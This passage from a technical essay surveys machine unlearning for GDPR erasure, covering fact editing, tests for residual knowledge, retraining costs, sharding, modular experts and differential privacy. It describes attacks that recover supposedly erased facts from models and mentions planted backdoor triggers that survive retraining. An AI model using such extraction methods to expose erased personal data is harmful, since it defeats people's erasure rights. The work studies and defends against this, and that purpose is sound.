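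These scores count an edit as successful if the new answer is more probable than the old one. The new answer's average lead was 63 percentage points with paraphrases, compared with 98 for the original wording. Suppose that after the edit a paraphrased question gives the vague ending a probability of 0.5 and "fraud" 0.3. The edit counts as successful, but three in ten users who ask that question would still learn about the conviction.

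Reversing the question is a bigger problem. "Who went to prison for defrauding the sports club?" starts from the club, so the model looks up a different key, and the edit tied to her name may have no effect. The ROME paper acknowledges that its edits work in only one direction and that the reverse fact needs a separate edit.

An edit may also leave in place other facts that imply the conviction. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) built a test of 5,000 edits to see whether models also update what an edit implies. In the woman's case, this would be like asking about her under her maiden name, what the club's former treasurer did, or what the maximum sentence is for her offence. The test also checks that unrelated facts about her, such as her mother's name, stay the same. Three editing methods, tried on five models,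 often failed to update the implied facts. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) notes that edited models do worst on questions that combine two facts, and that results generally get worse with each further step.

Such failures merely leave an inconsistency when the edit corrects a football player's club, but they undo the erasure in the woman's case. If the model still outputs that she served two years and repaid the club, readers can infer the fraud without seeing the word.

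Cohen and colleagues got their best results by stating the new fact in the prompt without changing the weights, which is again output suppression. One later method, *ChainEdit* (2025), uses logical rules to extend an edit to the facts it implies. This could cover the maiden name, but no general rule links a repayment to a fraud.

Repeatedly editing the same model causes a different problem. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that models edited repeatedly with the original ROME could collapse. A corrected version, r-ROME, fixed the sudden collapse, but performance on other tasks still declines slowly as edits accumulate. Handling ten thousand requests this way could therefore do much more damage than making one correction.

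### Deciding what belongs in the forget set

All these methods assume that someone has already decided what the model should forget. Maini and colleagues treat finding the forget set as a separate problem, outside their benchmark. In *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025) observe that in a generative model the target is often a fact or concept that neither the model nor the data represents explicitly.

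The woman's letter links to three pages, but the blog and other texts may tell the same story, and a search for her name will also find the dentist. If the forget set omits the blog, a retain term could train the model on the conviction again while the forgetting term tries to remove it. Including the dentist's website harms someone who made no request. Unlearning can sometimes work with an incomplete forget set. In tests with corrupted training data, RELOAD still worked when the developer had identified only a tenth of the bad examples. But corrupted examples tend to share a fault that an algorithm can detect, and scattered mentions of one person may not.

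Her pages also contain other people's information. One report may name the judge, quote a victim and describe how the club recovered. Gradient ascent on the full text makes the model less likely to produce any of it, although the victim may want the story remembered. The developer could select only the sentences about her, or write new questions and answers about the conviction, as in TOFU. Either way, a person has to decide which information counts as her data. TOFU tests the removal of everything about a person, which she hasn't asked for, and leaves the removal of a single fact about someone to future work.

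Choosing the retain set is no easier. Maini and colleagues suggest text close in meaning to the forget set, because unlearning damages nearby knowledge most. But *The WMDP Benchmark* reports that RMU worked better with general Wikipedia text, because closely related material could teach the model the unwanted knowledge again. For the woman, the closest material would be other pages about the sports club, including the list that names her as treasurer.

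A person may object to a statement that is not in any document, such as the murders that ChatGPT invented about the Norwegian man, or a conviction that a model infers from separate pages. A developer could still write the statement down and use it as the forget set. That might stop the model from producing the statement, but it would not remove the influence of any training data.

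## Tests of whether the information is gone

Suppose the developer has used one of these methods on the woman's three news pages, and the model now answers questions about her exactly as if it had never been trained on them. The conviction may still be in its weights, because very different weights can produce the same answers. In a toy model whose output is $a \times b$, for example, the weight $a$ stores the fact and the weight $b$ controls whether it reaches the output. Setting either weight to zero makes the output zero, but if the developer zeroes $b$, the fact remains in $a$, and a small change to $b$ brings it back into the output.

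Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that a small language model can retain traces of knowledge that no longer appears in its outputs. They trained one model on English and Korean text and another, the "oracle", on the English text alone. They then trained the first model to match the oracle's output probabilities in both languages until almost no difference remained. Judged by its outputs, the first model had unlearned Korean. But when they trained both models on Korean text, it learned much faster than the oracle did. A third model, which had started from random weights and been trained to match the same outputs, learned Korean at about the oracle's pace. The first model's faster learning must therefore have come from what was left in its weights.

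Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, offer a definition of removal that covers such cases. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if

$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity helps to predict another. Imagine that the court had convicted the woman of forgery and the newspapers had reported that instead. After true removal, nobody could tell from the weights which of the two had happened. Researchers can't calculate this quantity for a large model, so they try to get the answer out by various means.

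### Reading the internal layers

A model often forms its answer well before its last layer. Patil, Hase and Bansal used this to test fact editing in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (2023). They took 587 facts that GPT-J, an older open model, could state correctly, and used ROME to make it reply with a meaningless word. They then converted the model's internal representations at several layers into word probabilities, as if each layer were the last, and collected up to 20 candidate answers. The deleted answer was among them 38% of the time. Rewording the question, which requires no access to the weights, recovered it 29% of the time with 20 attempts.

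Other edits left more of the information in the model. After edits with MEMIT, a method related to ROME that spreads the change over several layers, 89% of the answers in a second set of questions could be recovered from the internal layers. When the edit replaced the true answer with a specific false one, the true answer was still among the candidates for more than 98% of the facts in the first set. A developer who corrects someone's date of birth this way might therefore leave the wrong date inside the model.

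Patil and colleagues allow 20 guesses because a person who asked a company to delete her work address would hardly be satisfied if it still appeared on a short list. That is reasonable, but the percentages include lucky guesses. If the answer is a country, 20 informed guesses will often include it even when the model never learned the fact.

A newer approach is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal representations. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) trained probes to recognise whether a text had been in the forget set, and estimated how much of this information the original and unlearned models shared. One bit would be enough to tell with certainty whether a text was in the set. For a Llama model with 8 billion weights that had unlearned invented authors from TOFU, the estimate was 0.41 bits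 after gradient ascent, 0.26 after NPO and 0.08 after RMU. For a model retrained without those authors it was 0.002, so the measure falls almost to zero when the data was not used in training.

The probes detect only that a text was in the forget set, which reveals much less than detecting the word "fraud" would. Some of the signal may come from the unlearning itself. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which an unlearned model's representations of forgotten authors formed a separate cluster, far from those of both retained authors and authors the model had never seen. A probe could easily pick out such a cluster. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning*, similarly found that an unlearned image classifier alone can reveal which class its developer removed. A mark like this in a language model might let an outsider infer that somebody had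 asked the company to forget the woman.

RMU's low score is also weaker evidence of removal than it looks, because RMU scrambles the representations that a probe reads. Deeb and Roger point out that probes fail on RMU models from which other methods can still extract the knowledge. The size of the internal change is no better a guide. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, compared 12 unlearning methods and found that methods with similar forgetting scores could change a model's internals very differently. They treat a large change as evidence that the method altered the model, but not as proof that it removed anything.

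### Putting internal features back

In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) both read a model and intervened in it. They fine-tuned an image classifier, which had already learned general visual features from a very large collection of pictures, to sort images into ten classes. They then tried 12 methods for making it forget one class, such as birds.

A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal representations into simpler features, identified 20 features specific to birds. Switching these off in the original model cut its accuracy on birds by at least 95 percentage points and hardly affected the other classes. For each bird picture, the researchers then changed the value of these features in the unlearned model:

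$$\hat h = h_{\text{unl}} + \alpha\,(h_{\text{orig}} - h_{\text{unl}}).$$

Here $h_{\text{unl}}$ is the feature's value in the unlearned model and $h_{\text{orig}}$ is its value in the original. Setting $\alpha = 1$ would copy the original value, but they used $\alpha = 10$, which goes well past it. If the rest of the unlearned model then recognised the bird, they concluded that the method had only suppressed the class. The table shows accuracy on birds for some of the methods.

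| Method | After unlearning | Restored at layer 8 | Restored at layer 9 | Restored at layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on random labels | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SalUn | 0% | 63.3% | 72.8% | 96.3% |
| Fine-tuning again without birds | 0% | 95.7% | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| CF-K | 12.2% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 27.2% |
| EU-K | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most methods failed the test, and so did the control (third row), a model that the researchers fine-tuned afresh without any birds, starting from the same general-purpose model. Jang and colleagues attribute its high scores to the earlier training, which had already taught the model what birds look like. This is plausible, and it suggests that a company that repeats only the last stage of training may leave the information in place. But the test also feeds in strongly amplified signals from a model that does know birds, so some of the restored information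 may come from the test rather than the model being tested.

EU-K, which resets some of the layers, shows that these signals are not enough on their own. Its score of zero is hard to interpret. If the reset layers come after the layer where the researchers put the features back, the score shows that the later layers can't use the features, but not that the earlier layers have lost them. A low score elsewhere may just mean that the intervention disrupted the model, since it reduced CF-K's accuracy from 12.2% to 0.1% at layer 8. The researchers caution that their results cover whole classes of images and may not carry over to language models. They also caution that sparse autoencoders can find features even in a model with random weights.

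### Retraining on different facts

If unlearning suppresses a group of facts without erasing them, retraining the model on some of them may bring back the rest. Deeb and Roger tested this on sets of 785 facts, such as the years of twentieth-century events. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn every fact in a set, briefly retrained it on 628 of them and tested it on the other 157. Knowing that Pac-Man was released in 1980 doesn't reveal that Juan Carlos became king of Spain in 1975, so a model that gets the second date right after retraining on the first must already have had it in its weights.

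The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the 157 facts divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For knowledge from the main training run, it was at least 88% for all three methods tested: RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, and training on wrong answers. This slightly overstates how much knowledge was recovered, because the questions had four options and guessing earns 25%. If the original model scored 80%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean the unlearned model scored 70.4%, which is about 83% of the original model's margin over guessing.

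Applying RMU more heavily did not prevent the information from being recovered. Retraining still brought back most of the forgotten dates, even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on the knowledge the model was supposed to keep to 25%.

The result was different for facts that the model had learned in a short final round of training. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned it on invented people's birth years and then made it unlearn them. The recovery rate was again high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods, not far above chance. An early version of their paper had reported recovery for those two methods as well. A reviewer's question led them to discover that some names appeared twice with different birth years, and most of that recovery disappeared once they fixed this. TOFU adds its fictional authors in the same way, so it may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for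 the woman's conviction.

### Ruling out new learning

Retraining can also teach a model the fact again. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) warns that fine-tuning on retained data alone may teach a model about the forget set, even if the model never saw that set. If researchers retrained the company's model on a page about a club treasurer who went to prison, they would supply much of the information they were testing for. *BLUR* (2025) found that retraining recovers more when its text overlaps more with the forgotten text, as one would expect if some of the recovery were new learning.

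Retraining data that resembles the forgotten data only in form is less likely to reteach the forgotten information. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), retraining on sentences about the same people in a different format did not bring back the forgotten answers, but retraining on sentences about other people in the same format did. The sentences about other people contained nothing about the forgotten people, so they can only have made information already in the model easier to reach.

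The best control is a model that never learned the facts. Deeb and Roger took a model that had not seen the invented birth years, trained it on four-fifths of them and tested it on the rest. Its best score was 31.2%, only a little above guessing. This control does not cover the real facts, so the 88% figure for those depends on the argument that one fact reveals nothing about another. RMU's high recovery rate on the birth years, where the control applies, makes that argument more convincing.

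*Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), which evaluates models that handle both images and text, gives the same extra training to the unlearned model and to a model trained only on the retain set. It counts consistently faster recovery by the unlearned model as evidence of leftover information. A high final score after unlimited retraining is not enough evidence, because any model will eventually learn the material.

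Comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one can reverse a test's conclusion. Mandal and Gottwald gave 20 examples of a forgotten class to unlearned image generators and to a generator retrained without that class. Every unlearned generator then produced fewer images of the class than the retrained one for handwritten digits, but more for celebrity faces. They ran each test only once, on small samples, but the digit results show that it is normal for a model to produce some images of a class after seeing a few examples, even if it was never trained on that class before.

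Results without such a control are difficult to judge. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that a model can appear robust when researchers retrain it on retained data, yet return most of the forgotten content when they add the forget set. The model may have newly learned some of that content, because the forget set contains the answers. The problem is clearer in tests that feed a model specially optimised numbers in place of words. Ren and colleagues report that these numbers can make a model produce text it has never seen, so the tests are useless for determining what it remembers.

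### Compressing the weights

Compression avoids this objection because it adds no facts. People often store a model's weights with fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware, a process called quantization. In its simplest form, the software rounds each weight $w$ to the nearest multiple of a step $\Delta$:

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{N-1}},$$

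where $N$ is the number of bits for each weight. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 200. With 4 bits the step is 25, and with 8 bits it is about 1.6. If unlearning has moved a weight from 30 to 34, 4-bit rounding turns both values into 25 and erases the change. With 8 bits they become about 29.7 and 34.4, so the change survives.

Unlearning methods make only small changes to a model's weights, to avoid damaging the rest of the model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, showed that rounding the weights can undo much of the unlearning. Among methods with a retain term, models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and 83% after their weights were rounded to 4 bits. The table gives the paper's results for models that had unlearned the Harry Potter books, scored from 0 to 100 by how closely the output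 matched the original text.

| Model | Uncompressed | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the books | 14.3 | not given | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent + retain penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO + retain training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO + retain penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

The retrained model hardly changes, so compression doesn't create the text. The compressed weights are calculated from the unlearned ones, and whatever they contain about the books must have been there already. This makes the experiment some of the clearest evidence that unlearning can leave text in the weights. (The average of 21% before compression is less telling, since even the retrained model gets some of the text right.)

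Zhang and colleagues tried a remedy that makes larger changes to the parts of the model most closely tied to the forget set. With NPO and retain training, the 4-bit score fell from 66.0 to zero, but the uncompressed model also got worse at answering questions about material it was supposed to keep. Combined with gradient ascent, the remedy reduced a score for truthful answers from 35.1 to 0.2.

Newer methods do better on this test. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that its model's score for repeating the Harry Potter text was almost unchanged after 4-bit compression, at 0.87. On news articles, the same score rose by 4.69 points to 5.79, which is still low, but the score for answering questions about the articles rose by more than nine points. *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent recovery at either 8 or 4 bits.

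### Methods that hold up better

Lee and colleagues' experiment with Korean also suggested distillation as a remedy. In distillation, a new model (the student) is trained to copy the outputs of another (the teacher). Lee and colleagues first made the teacher unlearn a skill in the usual way, then distilled it into a student with random starting weights. Because the student copies the teacher's outputs but not its weights, it tends not to pick up information that doesn't show in those outputs. These students relearned the forgotten skill much more slowly than their teachers and, in some cases, almost as slowly as a model trained without the data.

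Training a student from scratch is expensive, so they also tested a compromise called UNDO. It shrinks the unlearned model's weights, mixes in random noise and then repairs the damage by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is the noise, $\beta$ sets its scale and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model it replaces. More damage gives better protection but takes longer to repair. In the small experiments, the strongest settings matched a model trained without the data while using 60% to 80% of the computation.

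UNDO worked less well on Google's Gemma 2 2B. It made dangerous knowledge harder to relearn than ordinary unlearning did, but its general knowledge score was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect they distilled too briefly, on text amounting to 0.015% of the original training data.

Distillation looks less suited to the woman's request. The experiments removed broad abilities, such as Korean or multiplication, rather than one fact about one person. The student is also trained to match the teacher's outputs, so if the teacher still gives "fraud" a raised probability after her name, the student may learn that too.

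Other recent methods are designed to resist retraining. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that older methods mostly change the dominant directions in a model's representations, which retraining easily restores. Its method changes the minor directions instead, and retraining recovered less, including in tests on the dates of historical events. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) retrained its model on some of the forgotten facts and recovered little beyond those facts. A model from *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) relearned forgotten authors more slowly than models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO, but faster than a model retrained without those authors.

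A good score on ordinary tests doesn't predict resistance to retraining. *BLADE* (2026) describes a method that scored 0.97 out of 1 on a combined measure of forgetting and retained ability, but performed worse when its developers retrained the model on the data it was meant to forget.

### What the tests prove in law

These tests may count as means "reasonably likely to be used" under the GDPR because the EDPB considers direct access to the model, which the developer has, as well as access by ordinary users. A developer could object that no real user reads internal layers or retrains a model to find out about one woman. For a chatbot on a company's servers, this is true only of ordinary users, who can do little more than reword their questions.

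The objection is strongest against the test that restores internal features, because it requires the original model, and anyone who has that model could ask it about the woman. A company should therefore also delete the old version. The objection also applies to retraining on other forgotten facts, since an outsider would seldom know what else the company had unlearned. *Unlearning That Lasts* leaves the forget data out of its main threat model for a similar reason.

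The objection is much weaker for models that anyone can download. People compress these models to run them on their own computers and fine-tune them for their own purposes, and either change could bring back a fact without anybody trying to recover it. A law firm that fine-tuned a model on court reports might bring back the woman's conviction, though none of these experiments tested such a case.

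Passing the available tests doesn't prove that the information is gone either. Patil and colleagues designed a defence against one way of reading a model's internal layers. It cut that method's success rate from 37% to 4%, but a closely related method still found the answer 20% of the time. Their best defence reduced both rates to below 3%, but rewording the question still worked in 28% of cases. Deeb and Roger tried a wider range of settings and recovered knowledge from a model whose developers had specifically protected it against retraining. They acknowledge that their test could miss facts hidden separately, each in a different place in the model.

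A well-controlled test that recovers the information can disprove a developer's claim to have removed it, even if the model passed many earlier tests. A company can repeat the tests on its own servers as methods improve and take the model offline if one recovers the information, but it can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

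## Retraining without the data

Retraining a model without the data removes the need to test it for traces of that data. If a developer deletes the woman's three news pages from the training files and trains a new model from random weights, those pages are never used in its training.

### The formal standard

Exact unlearning requires an unlearned model to follow the same probability distribution as one trained without the forget set. With training set $D$ and forget set $F$, this means that for every set $B$ of possible models,

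$$\Pr[\text{Unlearn}(\text{Train}(D), F) \in B] = \Pr[\text{Train}(D \setminus F) \in B].$$

For example, let $B$ contain every model that gives "fraud" a probability above 0.1 after the woman's name. If 3% of training runs without her pages would produce a model in $B$, then 3% of unlearned models must be in $B$ too. The same must hold for sets defined by a model's internal layers or by how fast it relearns, so no test of the finished model can distinguish unlearning from retraining better than chance.

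Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, stress that unlearning is a property of the procedure. Training runs on different data can give the same weights, so an outsider can't tell from the weights which data produced them. The definition also allows any shortcut that leads to the same distribution of models as retraining from scratch.

### What a full retraining costs

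*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens, which took three days on 512 Nvidia H100 processors, or about 37,000 processor-hours. The computation needed is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens. The larger Apertus model has ten times as many weights and was trained on 15 times as many tokens, so retraining it at the same efficiency would take about 5.5 million processor-hours. That is 56 days on 4,096 processors, and about $11 million at an assumed price of $2 per processor-hour. The developer would then have to repeat the further training that turns the model into a chatbot, and test the result again.

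No company would retrain its model for each request. Cooper and colleagues mention the obvious alternative of collecting requests and handling them all in one periodic run. But the GDPR gives the company one month to act, or three if it can justify an extension. Even if the company always got the full three months, about 91 days, it would have to start a run at least every 35 days, because a request that arrives just after one run has started must wait for the next, which takes 56 days. On average, 1.6 runs would be in progress at any time only to handle deletions. One run a year would be far cheaper, but some people would wait 14 months.

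A developer could save part of the work by restarting from a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before the unwanted data first appeared. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) built a system that logs the order of the training examples, the random seeds and the learning rates, then replays the run with the deleted records replaced by dummies that have no effect. In a short further training run on a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights, the replay matched a separate reference run bit for bit. This target is narrower than the formal standard because the replay reproduces one particular training history, not the distribution of fresh runs.

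It also saves little time. If $m$ deleted records lie at random positions in a single pass through the data, the expected share of the run to replay is about

$$\frac{m}{m+1}.$$

For the woman's three pages that is 75%, and for 20 records it is 95%. In the Pythia test, deleting a random 5% of the records took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 seconds for the original run. The method needs a log from the beginning of training, so it doesn't work for a model already trained without one.

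### Splitting the data into shards

Bourtoule and colleagues' method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), limits how much of the system any one record can affect. The developer divides the training set at random into, say, 20 shards and trains a separate model on each, with no exchange between the models. The developer also divides each shard into slices. The shard's model trains on the first slice, then on the first two, and so on, and the developer saves a checkpoint before adding each slice. The system classifies a new example by a vote of all 20 models.

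When someone asks for a deletion, the developer finds the record's shard and slice, deletes the record, and retrains that shard's model from the last checkpoint before that slice. The other 19 models were never trained on the record. The developer must also delete any later checkpoints from the affected shard, because they were trained on it.

One request therefore touches one shard, or 5% of the data. A batch of $K$ requests that land at random among $S$ shards misses a given shard with probability $(1-1/S)^K$, so the expected number of shards to retrain is

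$$S\left(1-\left(1-\frac{1}{S}\right)^{K}\right).$$

With 20 shards, and ignoring the savings from slices, this gives:

| Requests | Shards affected by one batch | Data retrained in one batch | Total if handled one by one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 2.9 | 14% | 15% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 64% | 100% |
| 60 | 19.1 | 95% | 300% |

A company that handles each request as it arrives will have done as much work as a full retraining after 20 requests. If it batches requests instead, sharding saves almost no work for a batch of 60, which agrees with Bourtoule and colleagues' finding that sharding stops helping at about three requests per shard. For a single request, slicing also cuts the work of retraining the affected shard by at most a third on average.

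Based on Google's experience with delisting, Bourtoule and colleagues expected few requests, on the order of one per million records. For a training set of a billion documents, that is still a thousand requests, easily enough to affect all 20 shards if they arrive in one batch. One person's request can also affect several shards. The woman's three pages are probably in three different shards, and the songwriter's much-reprinted lyric is probably in all 20. The developer could put records that people are likely to withdraw into the same few shards, but Bourtoule and colleagues warn that grouping people in this way may make a model less fair.

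Sharding also reduces accuracy, by an amount that depends on the task. On a set of shopping records with two classes, SISA with 20 shards handled eight requests 4.63 times faster than full retraining and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, which has 1.3 million pictures in 1,000 classes, it was only 1.36 times faster for 39 requests, and the correct label was among the top five guesses 19 percentage points less often. The loss was larger on ImageNet because each model was trained on only 64 examples per class, compared with about 6,250 for the shopping records. Averaging the models' probabilities instead of counting their votes improved accuracy somewhat.

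SISA is even less suited to language models. Voting works for tasks with few possible answers, and *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) had to replace it for other tasks, such as generating data. Twenty language models could average their probabilities for the next token, but the company would have to run all of them for every token. Each would be trained on only a twentieth of the text, so a fact that appears on three pages would be in the training data of three models at most. Those three might memorise it more firmly than one large model would, since the *Hubble* experiments found that memorisation depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the training set. Ren and colleagues note that more shards reduce the retraining needed for each deletion but leave more models to train and maintain. *FIT to Forget* (2026) dismisses SISA as prohibitively expensive for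 modern language models.

SISA's exact guarantee assumes that people choose what to delete without reference to the published models, as *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) explains. The woman's request does not meet this assumption. She wrote to the company because she had seen the chatbot's answer, which depended partly on how the developer happened to divide the data. After the deletion, no remaining model has trained on her pages, but the two distributions may no longer be strictly equal. Drawing the shards independently of one another allows a guarantee that covers requests like hers.

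### Exact deletion for fine-tuning data and classifiers

Exact unlearning takes much less computation when the data was added late in training. In *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues (2024) start from a finished model and add adapters, small sets of extra weights, to its layers. They train the first adapter on the first slice of private data, freeze it, train the second on the first two slices, and so on. If a request concerns the third of five slices, the developer switches off the last three adapters and keeps the first two, without retraining or interrupting the service. A request concerning the first slice would disable every adapter, so the developer trains several copies in advance, with the slices in different orders, and switches to the one that has lost the fewest adapters.

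*Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale* (2025) instead fine-tunes a separate model for each contributor and merges up to 2,500 of them, so that the developer can later remove one contributor's model. Either design would work for a user who withdraws consent to training on her conversations, but not for the woman with the fraud conviction, because the news pages were in the original training data.

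Some classifiers can delete a record by subtracting its contribution from stored totals. *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (Tavory, Gade and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that sorts inputs into bins and stores only sums and counts of the corrections for each bin. The bins come from a small sample of the data, so deleting a record in that sample requires a complete rebuild. This happens for roughly one request in 200. A more accurate version removes only a record's label and keeps traces of the input, so it would be little help to a patient who wanted a clinic to delete her scan.

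Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, also delete by subtraction. Their result matched retraining, up to rounding error, in all 2,400 requests they tried. When every part of the model was open to exact deletion, it classified only 49% of pictures correctly on a standard ten-class test. With visual features from a public pretrained model it reached 98%, but the deletion guarantee then didn't cover the pictures used to learn those features. Both this method and the adapter method get much of their performance from earlier training that their guarantees don't cover.

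### Models with removable parts

FlexOlmo, from the American research institute Ai2, extends the idea to pretraining by giving each data owner a part of the model. It is a mixture of experts, in which a component called the router sends each token to a few of several subnetworks, or experts. For an input $x$, the output of a layer is

$$y = \sum_{i} g_i(x)\, M_i(x),$$

where $M_i$ is the expert of owner $i$ and $g_i(x)$ is the share that the router gives it. Everyone starts from a public model with frozen weights. Each owner trains one expert alongside it on private data, together with one row of the router, and hands over the weights but not the data. To withdraw, the owner asks the developer to delete that expert and its row. This needs no training, and as the other experts never used the owner's data, what remains is the model that the developer would have assembled without that owner.

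The one exception is an optional last step, in which the developer tunes the whole router on public text chosen to resemble each owner's data. If an expert is later removed, the remaining rows still depend slightly on it. To keep the deletion exact, the developer must repeat the step, which used five billion tokens, or skip it. Skipping it lowered the average score across 31 tasks from 52.4 to 51.3.

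When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and hardly changed elsewhere. The separation moderately reduces performance. In a test with four sets of data, FlexOlmo scored 47.8. An ordinary mixture of experts with the same computing budget scored 46.3, and one that used all the same data and about twice the computation scored 51.5.

A newspaper could use this design to withdraw its archive in an afternoon. The woman can't withdraw her pages this way because she doesn't have an expert of her own. If all three pages are in the news expert's training data, the developer has to discard the whole expert or retrain it without them. Shi and colleagues used 50 billion tokens to train their news expert, a twentieth of what they used for the public model. If the blog that retold her story is in the public data, exact deletion means retraining the public model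 and then every expert, since each expert was trained alongside it. The songwriter has the same problem with lyric sites and forums.

Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *FlexMoRE*, replaced most of FlexOlmo's experts with compact adapters. The best mixture had 10.75 billion weights instead of 33.27 billion and scored slightly higher, 47.18 against 45.46. According to Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026), the work is part of a Danish project for institutions, such as hospitals, that can't share their data. Smaller parts make it practical to have more contributors, and so to withdraw smaller collections of data.

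Not every modular model allows such a deletion. Ai2's *EMO* (2026) describes a model whose experts specialise by topic during joint training, and whose performance drops by only about three percentage points when users keep an eighth of them. Discarding its health experts would remove much of its medical ability, but any hospital records in the training data would also have influenced the parts that all topics share. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moves hazardous knowledge into experts that a developer can remove before release, then also applies a light round of RMU, the method that scrambles a model's internal representations. The combination works about as well as the best approximate methods but, like them, doesn't guarantee exact deletion.

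### What perfect retraining leaves behind

Retraining is exact only with respect to the data in the forget set, and a search for copies will usually miss some. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained image classifiers on data containing planted pictures with a hidden trigger that made the model give a wrong answer. When they identified only 10% of those pictures and retrained without them, the trigger still worked 76% to 100% of the time. Similarly, a lyric with a few hundred copies in the training data could remain in the model if the developer found only the copies on the best-known lyric sites.

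The retained data can also carry the influence of the deleted data. Developers use existing models to write, label and select training text for new ones. If the old chatbot wrote a summary of local fraud cases that is now in the training set, the new model can learn the conviction from it. In one of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiments, a model labelled 44,000 pictures for its own further training, and deleting some of the original records changed hundreds of those labels in each round. Their procedure found and corrected every one. To do the same, a company retraining a language model would have to regenerate everything the old model produced. Retraining the original also doesn't change any smaller model distilled from it, because the smaller model has its own weights.

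Copies of the old weights also stay in use, and anyone who has one can compare it with the new model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this on small models that they had deliberately overfitted. An attacker with only the new model could do no better than guess which records had been deleted. With both models, the attack scored 0.95 for a batch of 250 deletions and 0.9998 for a single deletion, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Large language models probably leak less, but exactness doesn't prevent the leak, because it is a property of the new model alone. Abdullah X adds that an exact replay doesn't erase backups, caches or old checkpoints, and that the log of record identifiers may itself be sensitive.

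Finally, the new model may still infer the conviction from other pages or find it through web search. A model can also reproduce some texts it never trained on because they are predictable. Shi and colleagues gave a model the openings of mathematical documents that were not in its training data, and it completed 0.1% of the documents almost word for word.

### Where the law asks for this much, and where it asks for less

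Exact unlearning is the best match for withdrawn consent, though it removes more than the GDPR requires if the model is otherwise anonymous. It would also satisfy an order like the one barring Suno from storing six songs in its model's parameters, if the developer found every copy of the songs. But it would again remove more than necessary, because retraining erases both the lyrics and what the model learned from them about rhyme or song structure, which copyright doesn't protect.

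Whether retraining helps with an erasure request depends on what the weights contain. If they contain the woman's conviction, retraining without every page that mentions it is the surest way to remove it, though regulators such as the CNIL may consider the cost disproportionate. If the old model never learned the conviction from her three pages, retraining would use millions of processor-hours and remove nothing about her. An objection to future training requires only that the company leave her data out of the next model's training files. A retrained model could still invent a crime, as ChatGPT did about the Norwegian father.

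## Differential privacy and certified removal

Exact unlearning requires a model to follow the same distribution as one retrained without the data. Differential privacy lets the two distributions differ by up to a stated amount. The developer applies this limit to every record during training, so it can restrict the influence of the woman's news pages years before she asks for their erasure. Certified removal uses the same kind of limit, but the developer changes the model only after a request.

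### A limit on one record's influence

A training procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two training sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and every set $B$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[\text{Train}(D) \in B] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{Train}(D') \in B] + \delta .$$

Epsilon ($\varepsilon$) limits the factor by which the record can change the probability of any outcome. Delta ($\delta$) is a small allowance for exceeding that limit.

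If epsilon is 2, the factor is $e^2$, or about 7.4. Suppose 1% of training runs would produce a model that names the woman's crime when one of the news pages is left out of the training data. With the page included, at most about 7.4% would, and the real effect may be much smaller.

The factors multiply when several records concern the same person. If the woman appears in ten records, the bound for her is epsilon 20, a factor of nearly 500 million. An outcome with a 1% chance could then become certain without violating the guarantee. If delta starts at one in nine billion, the same calculation raises it to about one in 120.

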